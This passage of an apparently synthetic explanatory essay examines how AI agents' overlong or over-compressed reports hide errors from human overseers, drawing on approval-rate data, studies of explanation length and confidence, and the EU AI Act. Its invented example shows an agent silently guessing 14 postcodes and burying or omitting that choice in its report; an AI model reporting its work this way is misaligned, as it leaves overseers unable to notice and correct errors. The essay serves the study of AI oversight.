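# Human oversight of AI systems through their reports: how overlong and over-compressed outputs hide errors

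## What a person needs from an AI system's report in order to supervise it

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as deliberately monitoring its operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, fixed criteria or the law call for it. They assess its success by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. The overseer must decide whether to accept, correct or stop the system's work. This person might be a radiologist checking an AI tool's reading of a brain scan, or a programmer supervising an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps using tools such as a web browser or a database.

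Overseers often see little of an AI system's work and instead read what the system wrote about it. A report, in the broad sense, is any text in which an AI system tells a person what it found or did. An answer gives only the result, such as a number or a diagnosis. A trace is the step-by-step record of the system's reasoning or actions that the user can see, such as commands, search results, and messages between agents. A summary is a shorter text that stands in for a trace or a source document. A final report is what an agent writes when it finishes a task, and it usually includes both results and some description of how the agent got them.

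### From approving steps to reading afterwards

Until recently, people commonly supervised a coding agent by approving its actions one at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced users were already approving fewer individual steps. In February 2026, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarised the company's analysis of millions of interactions. Top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a stretch. Experienced users approved fewer steps than beginners but interrupted more often when something looked unusual.

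In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, software checks each action and blocks the ones it classes as risky. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the change and reports that users had approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless, so a research vendor paid 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a request to approve a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the software blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The figures come from Anthropic and support its own product decision, and the testers worked in a mock environment where a careless click had no consequences.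 But the low stakes don't explain the decline, since they were the same throughout the session.

In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of the single permission requests. People do push back on a text that describes a whole piece of work, although some of those rejections will reflect a change of mind rather than a caught error.

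When people approve fewer steps along the way, more depends on what they read at the end. Nuro, an Anthropic customer, for instance, runs research agents overnight and reviews their finished code changes in the morning. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) separates outcomes that the human operator could inspect directly from those known only through evidence that software had generated. Testing changes in a copy of the system worked well for visible behaviour. The clearest failures occurred in backups, audits, monitoring and automated recovery, which the operator could not inspect directly. The study covers a single case with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether this way of working causes more or fewer defects.

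Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, sorts the oversight of agents by when it takes place. Steering happens before a run, when the user sets permissions, limits and instructions. Real-time monitoring happens during the run and may include pauses for approval. In post-hoc auditing, someone reconstructs from the outputs and records whether the agent did the work properly. Most research and many products lean towards auditing. Passi and Singh argue that, whatever the timing, users need to know the system's abilities and limits, observe its actions adequately, control what it may do, and have a chance to intervene in time. In the products they examined, developers put most effort into intervention and neglected knowledge and observation. They note that this is partly because a confirmation prompt usually takes less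 work to build than a readable record of the agent's actions.

In one case, researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, before naming two cities. To audit the answer, a person would have had to read a log about as long as a research paper.

Reading only the answer is also risky, because an answer can be acceptable even when the method is wrong. Passi and Singh observed this in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on fruit fly data. One task was to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off, by averaging the values for each fly and then averaging across the group. An agent returned a tidy file whose figures fell within the permitted tolerance, and the scientists at first believed it had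 succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the scientists could not have found the error from the figures alone.

A trace can also mislead overseers. Passi and Singh warn that models' explanations of their own reasoning are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Their evidence is qualitative, and they do not estimate how often these explanations mislead overseers.

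### An invented case: 1,200 customer records

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 1,200 customer records from an old database to a new one. The new database rejects any record without a postcode, and 14 of the old records have none. The agent has no instructions for this case, so it fills in the most common postcode in each customer's town. All the automatic checks pass, because they only test whether the postcode field is filled, not whether the postcode is correct. The wrong postcodes are silent errors, which are errors that produce no visible sign of failure. The agent has also made an assumption, which is a choice that affects the result and that the user did not specify.

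The agent then writes a 6,000-word account of the job. The guess comes up once, well past the middle:

> I loaded batch 12 of 12 (records 1,101–1,200) with no rejected rows. The NOT NULL constraint on postal_code failed for 14 rows, so I filled them with the most common value for the matching town and re-applied the constraint successfully. I converted 1,143 phone numbers to international format; the other 57 were already compliant. I rebuilt the index on customer_id. The source and target both have 1,200 rows. All 38 validation checks pass.

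Every statement in the extract is true, but it never uses the word "guess", and the reader needs to know that a "NOT NULL constraint" forbids blank fields and that the "modal value" is the most common one. The sentence ends by reporting success, as do the sentences around it. The full account takes 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

Alternatively the agent writes one line:

> 1,200 records migrated.

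This is also true, and an overseer can read it at a glance but cannot tell from it that any postcode was missing.

Four sentences would do:

> I moved all 1,200 customer records to the new database, and the record counts match. Fourteen customers had no postcode, and the new database does not accept a blank one, so I entered the most common postcode in each customer's town. These are guesses, and some are probably wrong. I listed the 14 customers in guessed_postcodes.csv, and their postcodes need checking before you post anything to them.

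A careful overseer who ignored the text and inspected the database would probably miss the guessed postcodes. A random sample of 20 records has only about a one-in-five chance of including any of the 14, and even then a guessed postcode looks exactly like a real one.

### Noticing, judging and acting

Design guidelines for AI products often focus on recovery, recommending easy ways to dismiss, edit or undo what the system has done. Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) argue in *AI-Resilient Interfaces* that before people can use these options, they must notice that there is something to question and then have enough context to judge it. An undo button doesn't help an overseer who reads "1,200 records migrated" and sees nothing to question.

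A reader can fail to notice a problem because the relevant fact is missing. In an example from Glassman and her co-authors, a user sees a spam filter's mistake when it lets an advertisement through, but may never know that a genuine message existed if the filter removes it. The one-line version of the migration report likewise omits the guess. A reader can also miss a fact in plain view because their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The 6,000-word account makes this more likely. Some choices are also hard to recognize as choices, such as a postcode that looks like a fact about the customer because it is in a postcode field.

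Glassman and colleagues propose a demanding standard for the context a person needs for judging: it must let the person form a well-informed opinion of their own, in parallel with the system's. A stricter version requires enough context that nothing further would change the person's choice. An explanation of why the system did something may not meet either standard. One of the three researchers searched the web for the recommended daily dose of folate in pregnancy and got two extracted answers that differed by a factor of ten. The discrepancy was large enough to notice, and she could judge it after opening the source pages, which showed that the higher dose was for pregnancies at raised risk of a particular birth defect. If the search engine had shown only one of the figures, she would have had little reason to check it. This is an anecdote from a working draft, but it shows how noticing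 and judging can depend on different pieces of information.

In the migration case, the four-sentence report gives the overseer the number of guesses, the method and the names of the customers. Whether the method is good enough depends on how the data will be used, which the agent may not know. Using the most common postcode in town is probably fine for counting sales by region, but not for posting replacement bank cards.

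A small cue sometimes supports judgment better than a full record. A scientist in the laboratory that Passi and Singh visited checked an agent's analysis of walking flies with a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. But the plot will still look plausible if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, which can happen when it passes data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

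To act, an overseer needs authority, time and a practical way to make corrections. In the migration case, the overseer can use the list of 14 customers to make them. An overseer who discovers the guess a month later, after the letters have gone out, has fewer options.

Research on pilots and military commanders describes much of this as situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1988 as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. The overseer of the migration would have to perceive that 14 postcodes are guesses, comprehend that some customers' addresses are now wrong, and foresee that the next mailing will not reach them. A novice may perceive as much as an expert and still fail to understand what the elements mean together. More data can make this harder if it arrives faster than a person can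 sort it.

Perception also depends on how closely a person looks. Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully than it deserves, typically after it has worked well for a while. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, reports that it occurs under heavy workload, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Someone who reads an agent's reports in between other jobs is in much the same position. Passi and Singh argue that an agent that is right most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users relax.

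### Measuring how well an overseer detects errors

To find out whether one kind of report helps people more than another, researchers have to count both misses, when an overseer accepts a faulty report, and false alarms, when an overseer flags a sound one. The hit rate, which is the share of faulty reports that the overseer flags, is a poor measure on its own because anyone can reach 100% by flagging everything.

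Imagine 100 reports, of which 20 are faulty, and two reviewers who read all of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reports flagged (hits) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Faulty reports accepted (misses) | 6 | 2 |
| Sound reports flagged (false alarms) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Correct verdicts overall | 86 | 50 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.8 | about 1.0 |

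B catches four more errors than A, but only 18 of B's 66 flags identify a real fault, compared with 14 of A's 22. The other 48 reports B sends back have nothing wrong with them. B is more suspicious than A and worse at telling faulty work from sound work.

Sensitivity is the name for that second ability, and researchers often measure it with a number called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose that each report leaves the reader with some degree of suspicion. Sound reports produce suspicion that varies around a low average, and faulty reports produce suspicion that varies around a higher one. The reader flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. d′ is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread (the standard deviation) around each. At zero the reader cannot tell the groups apart, and the larger the value, the less they overlap. The calculation converts both rates into positions on a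 normal curve and subtracts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

For A this gives 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. For B it gives 1.28 − 0.25, or about 1.0.

Lowering the threshold for flagging a report raises both hits and false alarms but does not change d′. Under the model, A would catch about 98% of faulty reports if A flagged as readily as B, with false alarms on 60% of sound reports, and B would catch about 40% if B flagged as sparingly as A. A warning label that makes readers suspicious of every report can therefore raise the hit rate without helping them tell which reports are wrong.

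With only 20 faulty reports in this example, the gap of 0.8 between the two reviewers has a standard error of roughly 0.5, so an experiment of this size could not rule out that they are equally sensitive.

An overseer is well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, so that verdicts they are 90% sure of are right about nine times in ten. If both reviewers in the example claimed to be 85% sure throughout, A would be well calibrated and B badly overconfident. Poor calibration is particularly dangerous with silent errors, because an overseer who feels sure has no reason to look again. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) missed such errors while feeling confident.

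Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, so each miss in the table is an instance of it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes overreliance as a substantial obstacle to detecting erroneous or unfair outputs, and notes that remedies such as training overseers or displaying confidence scores have helped only inconsistently. Rejecting correct outputs also makes oversight less effective. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only for oversight in which people intervene on wrong outputs and leave correct ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. B falls far short of this standard because B rejects most of the sound work.

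### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text as amended to July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This is a modest aim, because an overseer can know about automation bias and still have no way of finding errors such as 14 guessed postcodes.

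The European Commission's *Article 13* covers information for deployers, the organisations that use a system. The system must be transparent enough for them to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with instructions for use that contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information. The article applies that standard to the instructions, though it would also suit an agent's final report. Neither article sets a length or a format for what a system writes while it works. The wording still leaves room for a regulator to argue that an unreadable account defeats effective oversight.

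Neither article applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed it that summer. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of their link to the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent that copies customer records between databases would probably not count as high-risk, so the quality of its report would still be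 up to its developer and the company that uses it.

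## How long outputs hide errors and raise confidence

An overlong output, often called a wall of text, is a report with more text than its reader can check in the time available. The 6,000-word account of the customer-record migration is overlong for anyone with less than 25 minutes to read it. Extra length can cause an overseer to miss an error, either because they never reach the relevant sentence or because they take the amount of explanation as a sign that the work is sound.

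### Ten minutes with a 6,000-word account

Suppose the overseer has ten minutes and reads 240 words a minute. That covers 2,400 words, or 40% of the account. Suppose too that the sentence about the 14 postcodes is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, and that an overseer who reads it recognises the problem 70% of the time. The chance of catching the error is then 28%:

share read × chance of recognising the problem = 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28

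An expert who recognised the error every time they read it would still catch it only 40% of the time, because they couldn't read the whole report. Cutting the report to 2,400 words would help more, because the overseer could then read all of it and would catch the error 70% of the time. The four-sentence version has 67 words and takes about 17 seconds to read.

The 70% is an invented figure, and the calculation leaves out much of what readers do. Many skim, and an overseer who skimmed all 6,000 words in ten minutes would do better than the careful reader if they still recognised the problem more than 28% of the time at that speed. Others search for keywords. Searching for "failed" would take them straight to the right sentence, unless the account also mentions fifty harmless failures. Searching for "guess" would find nothing, because the agent never used the word. A heading helps if it names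 the problem, which "Batch 12 of 12" doesn't. Repetition also helps. If the agent mentioned the guess in two unrelated places, and each gave the overseer a separate 28% chance of catching it, the total chance would be about 48%.

In other respects 28% is probably too high. The guess comes well past the middle of the account, so an overseer who starts at the top and stops after ten minutes will not see it. An overseer who keeps reading may also become less likely to recognize it. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. A long log of successful steps could dull attention in a similar way, though reading a log is a different task from clicking through prompts.

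### How much text people get

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models released between February and June 2026 on 413 questions about US law. Practising attorneys wrote a reference answer to each question. Their answers averaged 536 words, and twelve of the thirteen models averaged more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers, at roughly 2,320 words. These take nearly ten minutes to read, compared with a little over two for the attorneys' answers, not counting the time needed to open any of the eleven or so authorities that a typical Sonnet answer cites.

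The researchers read the answers to the benchmark's public questions and found that most of the extra length was structure and exposition. The models added section headings, worked through every element of a statute, including those nobody would dispute, and recited background the question didn't call for. The attorneys stated the legal conclusion and the controlling authorities.

Errors were common in these long answers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9% of the questions completely right, and Sonnet 4.6 got 38.5%. With partial credit, both scored about 85%. A lawyer would therefore often have to find a missing exception or controlling case in a long answer that is mostly correct.

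AI-assisted bug reports are longer as well, though by a smaller margin. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The median length was 2,573 characters when AI had been involved and 1,636 otherwise. These counts include pasted code and logs, and they don't isolate AI writing, because "involved" covers everything from finding the bug to proposing a fix. Where the researchers could identify how AI was used, only about a third of the AI-assisted reports were written with it.

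### Reviewing AI-written code

Much of the field evidence on how people handle more AI output than they can read comes from code review. Programmers usually propose a change as a "pull request", which a colleague examines before it becomes part of the shared program. Code is the work itself rather than a report on it, but code reviewers, like readers of reports, have limited time to read.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.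 After the change, the share of pull requests with written comments from human reviewers fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that any human reviewed at all fell from 89% to 68%, and automated reviewers took up much of the work.

Quality did not visibly suffer. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) became slightly less common as a share of all changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that both measures miss many defects. Silent errors, for example, don't lead to a revert until someone notices them.

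At the company, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and spent about 20% longer in review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, also reports that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. That could mean that reviewers paid closer attention or that the code was harder to follow. The problem at the company seems to have been the total amount of code more than reviewers being lenient towards AI-written code.

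Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human reviewers in open-source AI research and development projects have been leaving fewer comments per thousand lines of code. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts may have produced it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that some studies find AI-written pull requests larger than human ones, while others find them smaller and more focused, depending on the agents and projects they include.

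For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Developers reported that the number and size of AI-assisted changes added to their burden and could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. Most said they now concentrate on higher-level matters such as design and intent (71% agreed and 14% disagreed). Those who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. About 9% of the people invited took part, and those who felt overloaded may have been more likely to respond. These are also opinions about review, and neither they nor the comment counts measure how many errors reviewers missed.

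### When more detail makes a mistake harder to see

A reader can also miss an error on a screen that takes only a few seconds to read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total, recruited online, estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. The model gave each feature of an apartment, such as floor area or number of bathrooms, a fixed value and added the values up. Some participants saw only the predicted price, while others also saw the value given to each feature. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight. They kept the apartments the same and matched the predictions, so that differences in behaviour would come from the display.

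In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. Participants who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this mistaken price than those who could not, even though the workings showed why it was wrong. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels. Results were less consistent for a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

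Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people, who then failed to notice the strange layout. They also considered anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the workings of the two-feature model guessed comparatively well, so for this apartment they could have started from a figure that was far too high. Participants guessed worst when they could see the workings of the eight-feature model.

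Two further experiments help to separate these explanations. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they were shown the model, and seeing its workings then did no harm. The other had 800 participants and dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction. Half of them also saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the workings again did worse without the message, but there was no significant difference among those who received it. Since the harm remained without the guessing step, anchoring on those guesses can't fully explain it. Overload fits the results better, although the researchers inferred it from the prices people estimated and did not track what they looked at.

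The display held only a short list of numbers, so this kind of distraction can occur in outputs far shorter than 6,000 words. The message is encouraging for report designers, but it worked because the researchers knew in advance which apartment was odd. An agent that fills in 14 postcodes could point to them because it has a record of which ones it filled in, but it cannot point to a mistake it has not detected.

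The participants were also members of the public reading a table of values, which is quite different from an engineer reading an agent's account. Later experiments use written explanations, including one in which 559 people judged answers accompanied by reasoning traces. Several of these experiments also record how sure people feel, which was secondary in the apartment experiments.

### Longer explanations and confidence

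Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model had answered a question correctly. Each participant saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations. The questions came from academic and professional multiple-choice tests and a trivia collection, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct.

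In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models produced by default. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and his co-authors measured this ability with the "area under the curve" (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the models had internally assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations therefore left out useful information about reliability that was available inside the models.

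The second experiment, with 179 participants, varied the length of the explanation (long, short or none) and the confidence expressed ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"). Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. With no explanation, participants saw only a statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Different participants saw different versions of the same question, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from that of the question's difficulty.

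People were more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and more confident with short ones than with none. The evidence for both differences was strong. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not improve, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no explanation. According to the researchers' statistical test, this result was about four times more likely if length had no effect on AUC than if it had one. The two scores convert to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25 under the usual normal-curve model, compared with about 1.8 for the better reviewer in the example of 100 reports.

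The researchers assigned "I am sure" and "I am not sure" without regard to whether the answer was correct, and the wording influenced participants' judgments. That would have contributed to these low AUC scores at every length, but it doesn't explain why longer text raised confidence.

Steyvers and colleagues think that participants processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue to quality. They cite a similar finding that readers judge longer peer reviews of scientific papers more favourably even when the reviews contain the same information. Few participants could have checked the content. On the multiple-choice questions, which they also had to answer themselves, they did about as well as the model, mostly by agreeing with it. An expert who can test each step might rely less on length, although participants who rated their knowledge of a subject more highly were not detectably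 better at judging the answers.

The longest explanations in this experiment were only a paragraph, so the results don't show that confidence keeps rising up to 2,000 or 6,000 words. Readers might well become impatient or suspicious when faced with that much text. Comparing long explanations with short ones is a cleaner test of length than comparing short ones with none, because going from no explanation to a short one adds a reason as well as words.

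### Wording that matches the model's confidence

People responded strongly to "I am not sure", so the phrase could help them if it appeared when the model was unsure. To estimate the benefit, the researchers took only the ratings from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and compared them with the ratings of default explanations from the first experiment. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between people's confidence and the rate of correct answers, so lower is better.

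| | Calibration error, default | Calibration error, matched wording | AUC, default | AUC, matched wording | AUC of the model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 0.781 |

Adding a few words improved both measures for all three models, which a hundred words of explanation had not done. The figures somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged over every possible choice of cut-offs is 0.649, which is still better than the default. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, produced similar gains.

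Participants who saw matched wording still did not answer more questions correctly. They could better tell which answers were doubtful but lacked the knowledge to replace them. An overseer is often in a better position, because they can send doubtful work back, or check it first, without knowing the right answer. The remedy works only if the model has some signal that it might be wrong and its wording follows that signal, because participants believed "I am sure" just as readily when the answer was wrong.

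### Explanations that persuade without informing

In a small experiment from January 2026, seeing a model's explanations made people more confident in their predictions about it but barely improved those predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. In a second phase, the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of the first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while the share of correct predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

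That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which chance could easily produce. The rise in confidence is much larger, but the explanations came in the second phase, so practice may account for some of it. The experiment also compared explanations with no explanations and did not vary their length. Predicting what a model will say next is also a different skill from spotting its mistakes. An overseer needs some ability to predict the model to know when to be careful, but the experiment did not directly measure missed errors.

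The volunteers' written reasons suggest how an explanation can mislead. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. Hong and Roth describe explanations like this as persuasive but not diagnostic, because the detail was plausible but had no bearing on the model's next answer. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that the model went on to apply. Overall, they draw a more favourable conclusion about explanations, partly because AI judges given the same kind of task improved much more than the people did.

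If explanations have the same effect on overseers, unread text becomes more dangerous. Someone who has read 40% of the migration account, and found only competent, successful work described in it, has a reason to feel sure about the other 60% and to stop reading. No experiment described here measured both how much people read and how confident they became, so this combined effect is only a plausible inference.

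### Whether length is a sign of quality

Trusting longer text makes sense if longer text is usually better. This was true in the legal benchmark, at least across models, as those that wrote longer answers tended to get more questions completely right. The rank correlation between length and accuracy was about 0.7, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. With only thirteen models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

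Drozdov and colleagues believe that this reflects the models' ability rather than the length of their answers. GPT-5.5 came second in accuracy with answers of about 990 words, among the shortest in the test, and the attorneys needed only 536 words for a complete answer. The scoring may also have favoured length. Each question had about nine required elements, so a longer answer had more chances to include them all, and the scoring did not penalise padding. A lawyer also usually works with one system, and a correlation between different models doesn't show whether that system's longer answers are more reliable than its shorter ones. The researchers warn that fluent, well-structured answers can look authoritative when the central legal conclusion is wrong.

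A much larger set of data on bug reports shows a similar pattern. About 51% of the AI-involved reports were highly complete, meaning they left out few or no details such as the steps that trigger the bug, compared with 34% of the others. Maintainers were more likely to confirm a bug when the report was complete. Yet when Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and the same three months, the AI-involved ones were no more likely to describe a real bug.

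The odds that maintainers would confirm a bug were roughly twice as high when the reporter had used AI to reproduce it, but not detectably different when the reporter had used AI to write the report. These are correlations, and they rest on an AI model's classification of the reports, with people resolving the cases where a second model disagreed. Maintainers also rejected 24% (8 of 34) of the test cases that reporters had explicitly labelled as AI-generated, compared with 5% of other test cases.

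One of the rejected reports, produced with Claude Sonnet 4.5, described several security holes in the program Browser-use. One of the holes required an attacker to change a particular web address. The project pointed out in reply that the address was fixed in the code, so no attacker could change it.

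## How compressed outputs hide errors

An over-compressed output is a report so short or dense that it omits or obscures what the reader needs to find an error. "1,200 records migrated" is an extreme example. The writer can leave out a fact, merge different cases into one count, drop the conditions that limit a claim, or keep everything but word it so tersely that only an insider can understand it.

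### When the fact is missing

An overseer with ten minutes had about a 28% chance of catching the guessed postcodes in the 6,000-word account. With only the one-line report, they have no chance, however carefully they read. The agent could have written the same sentence about a migration with no missing postcodes, so an overseer who sees only that sentence cannot distinguish the faulty job from a sound one, and their sensitivity (d′) is zero.

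Readers may not notice that something is missing, because they fill the gap with what they expect. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* describes how one of its researchers searched Google for how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age. An AI-generated answer gave rates of 5.1% to 6.9% for age groups over 35. These seemed high to her, but they fitted her belief that older mothers have more twins, and a second box further down gave the same figures. Both boxes drew on the same web page, which also gave an even higher rate for women under 35 and explained that all the figures came from assisted reproduction, where doctors often transfer more than one embryo. Glassman and colleagues point out that the answers quoted the numbers correctly but left out what a reader needed to interpret them.

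Summaries are more likely to omit some facts than others. *Gavel* (2026), a benchmark, compares summaries of long legal cases with a 26-item checklist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top performer, scored 0.97 out of 1 on the filing date but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on the three items about settlements. Across models, the median rate of giving too little detail was 76.5%, compared with 26.5% for giving too much. A filing date is a single value that a model can copy, while settlement terms, which many readers would most want to know, usually have several parts.

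### Checking a summary against its source

Glassman and her co-authors argue that the reader of an ordinary summary has no practical way to notice an omission. Whether a missing detail matters depends on the reader's purpose, which the system may not know. For example, the system might leave out a circumstance of the offence as minor when a judge would think it crucial. To notice, the judge would have to remember the contents of both the case file and the summary well enough to compare them, so the summary would save no time. In the migration case, checking that the four-sentence report left out nothing important would mean reading the 6,000-word account as well.

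A second AI system could compare the two texts and point out omissions. The researchers accept that this might catch more of them, but the reader would still depend on a system's judgment of what matters, and that system can also be confidently wrong. They prefer a display that keeps every word of the original and prints the less important ones in lighter shades of grey. A reader can skim the dark words and read the grey ones at any point. In user studies, people answered comprehension questions faster and more accurately with this display than with ordinary text. An earlier version let readers hide the palest words altogether, which the researchers consider a flaw because readers can't object to omissions they can't see.

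The argument is strongest for a reader who wants to be sure that nothing relevant is missing but has no idea what might be. Overseers often need less assurance than that.

Outside knowledge can replace a full reading of the agent's account. An overseer who remembers that the old database allowed blank postcodes can count the blanks in both databases, find 14 in the old one and none in the new one, and ask the agent to explain. This takes about a minute, but it works only because the overseer thought of postcodes. They might never think to ask whether the agent had also changed the customers' marketing preferences.

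Spot checks work for common errors. If the agent had guessed 120 of the 1,200 postcodes, a random sample of 20 records would include at least one guess about 88% of the time. With only 14 guesses, the overseer would need a sample of about 230 records for a 95% chance of including one. To recognise a guess, they would also have to compare each sampled record with the old database.

A list of exclusions takes the reader less time. The agent could add a line such as "This report leaves out changes to phone number formats and the rebuilding of an index", and an overseer who cared about phone numbers would know to ask. But a list written by the agent can include only what it recognised as a choice, and an agent that treats the postcodes as a solved technical problem may not mention them. An ordinary program that compares the two databases field by field would list every postcode that had changed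 from blank to filled, regardless of how the agent classified them. It would also list 1,143 reformatted phone numbers, so it would have to group changes by type to be readable. This method needs an original to compare with, so it works for a database migration but not for a piece of legal advice.

### One number for different cases

The figure of 1,200 is correct, but it combines 1,186 records that have the customer's own postcode with 14 that have a guessed one. A reader would treat the two groups differently, but the total doesn't separate them. "All 38 validation checks pass" has the same fault if some checks are much weaker than others.

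Even a separate count of the guesses can hide where they are concentrated. Suppose 12 of the 14 customers live in one village where the company has 15 customers. Guesses make up 1.2% of all postcodes but 80% of those in the village, and the "most common postcode" there is based on only three records. An overseer who read "14 postcodes guessed" would probably picture isolated cases scattered across the country. A breakdown by town would correct that impression and would add only a few words.

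A total is enough when the reader would treat every case it counts the same way. Someone who needs only the number of customers loses nothing if the agent reports only that there are 1,200. But the agent has to predict which differences each reader will care about.

### Conditions that disappear

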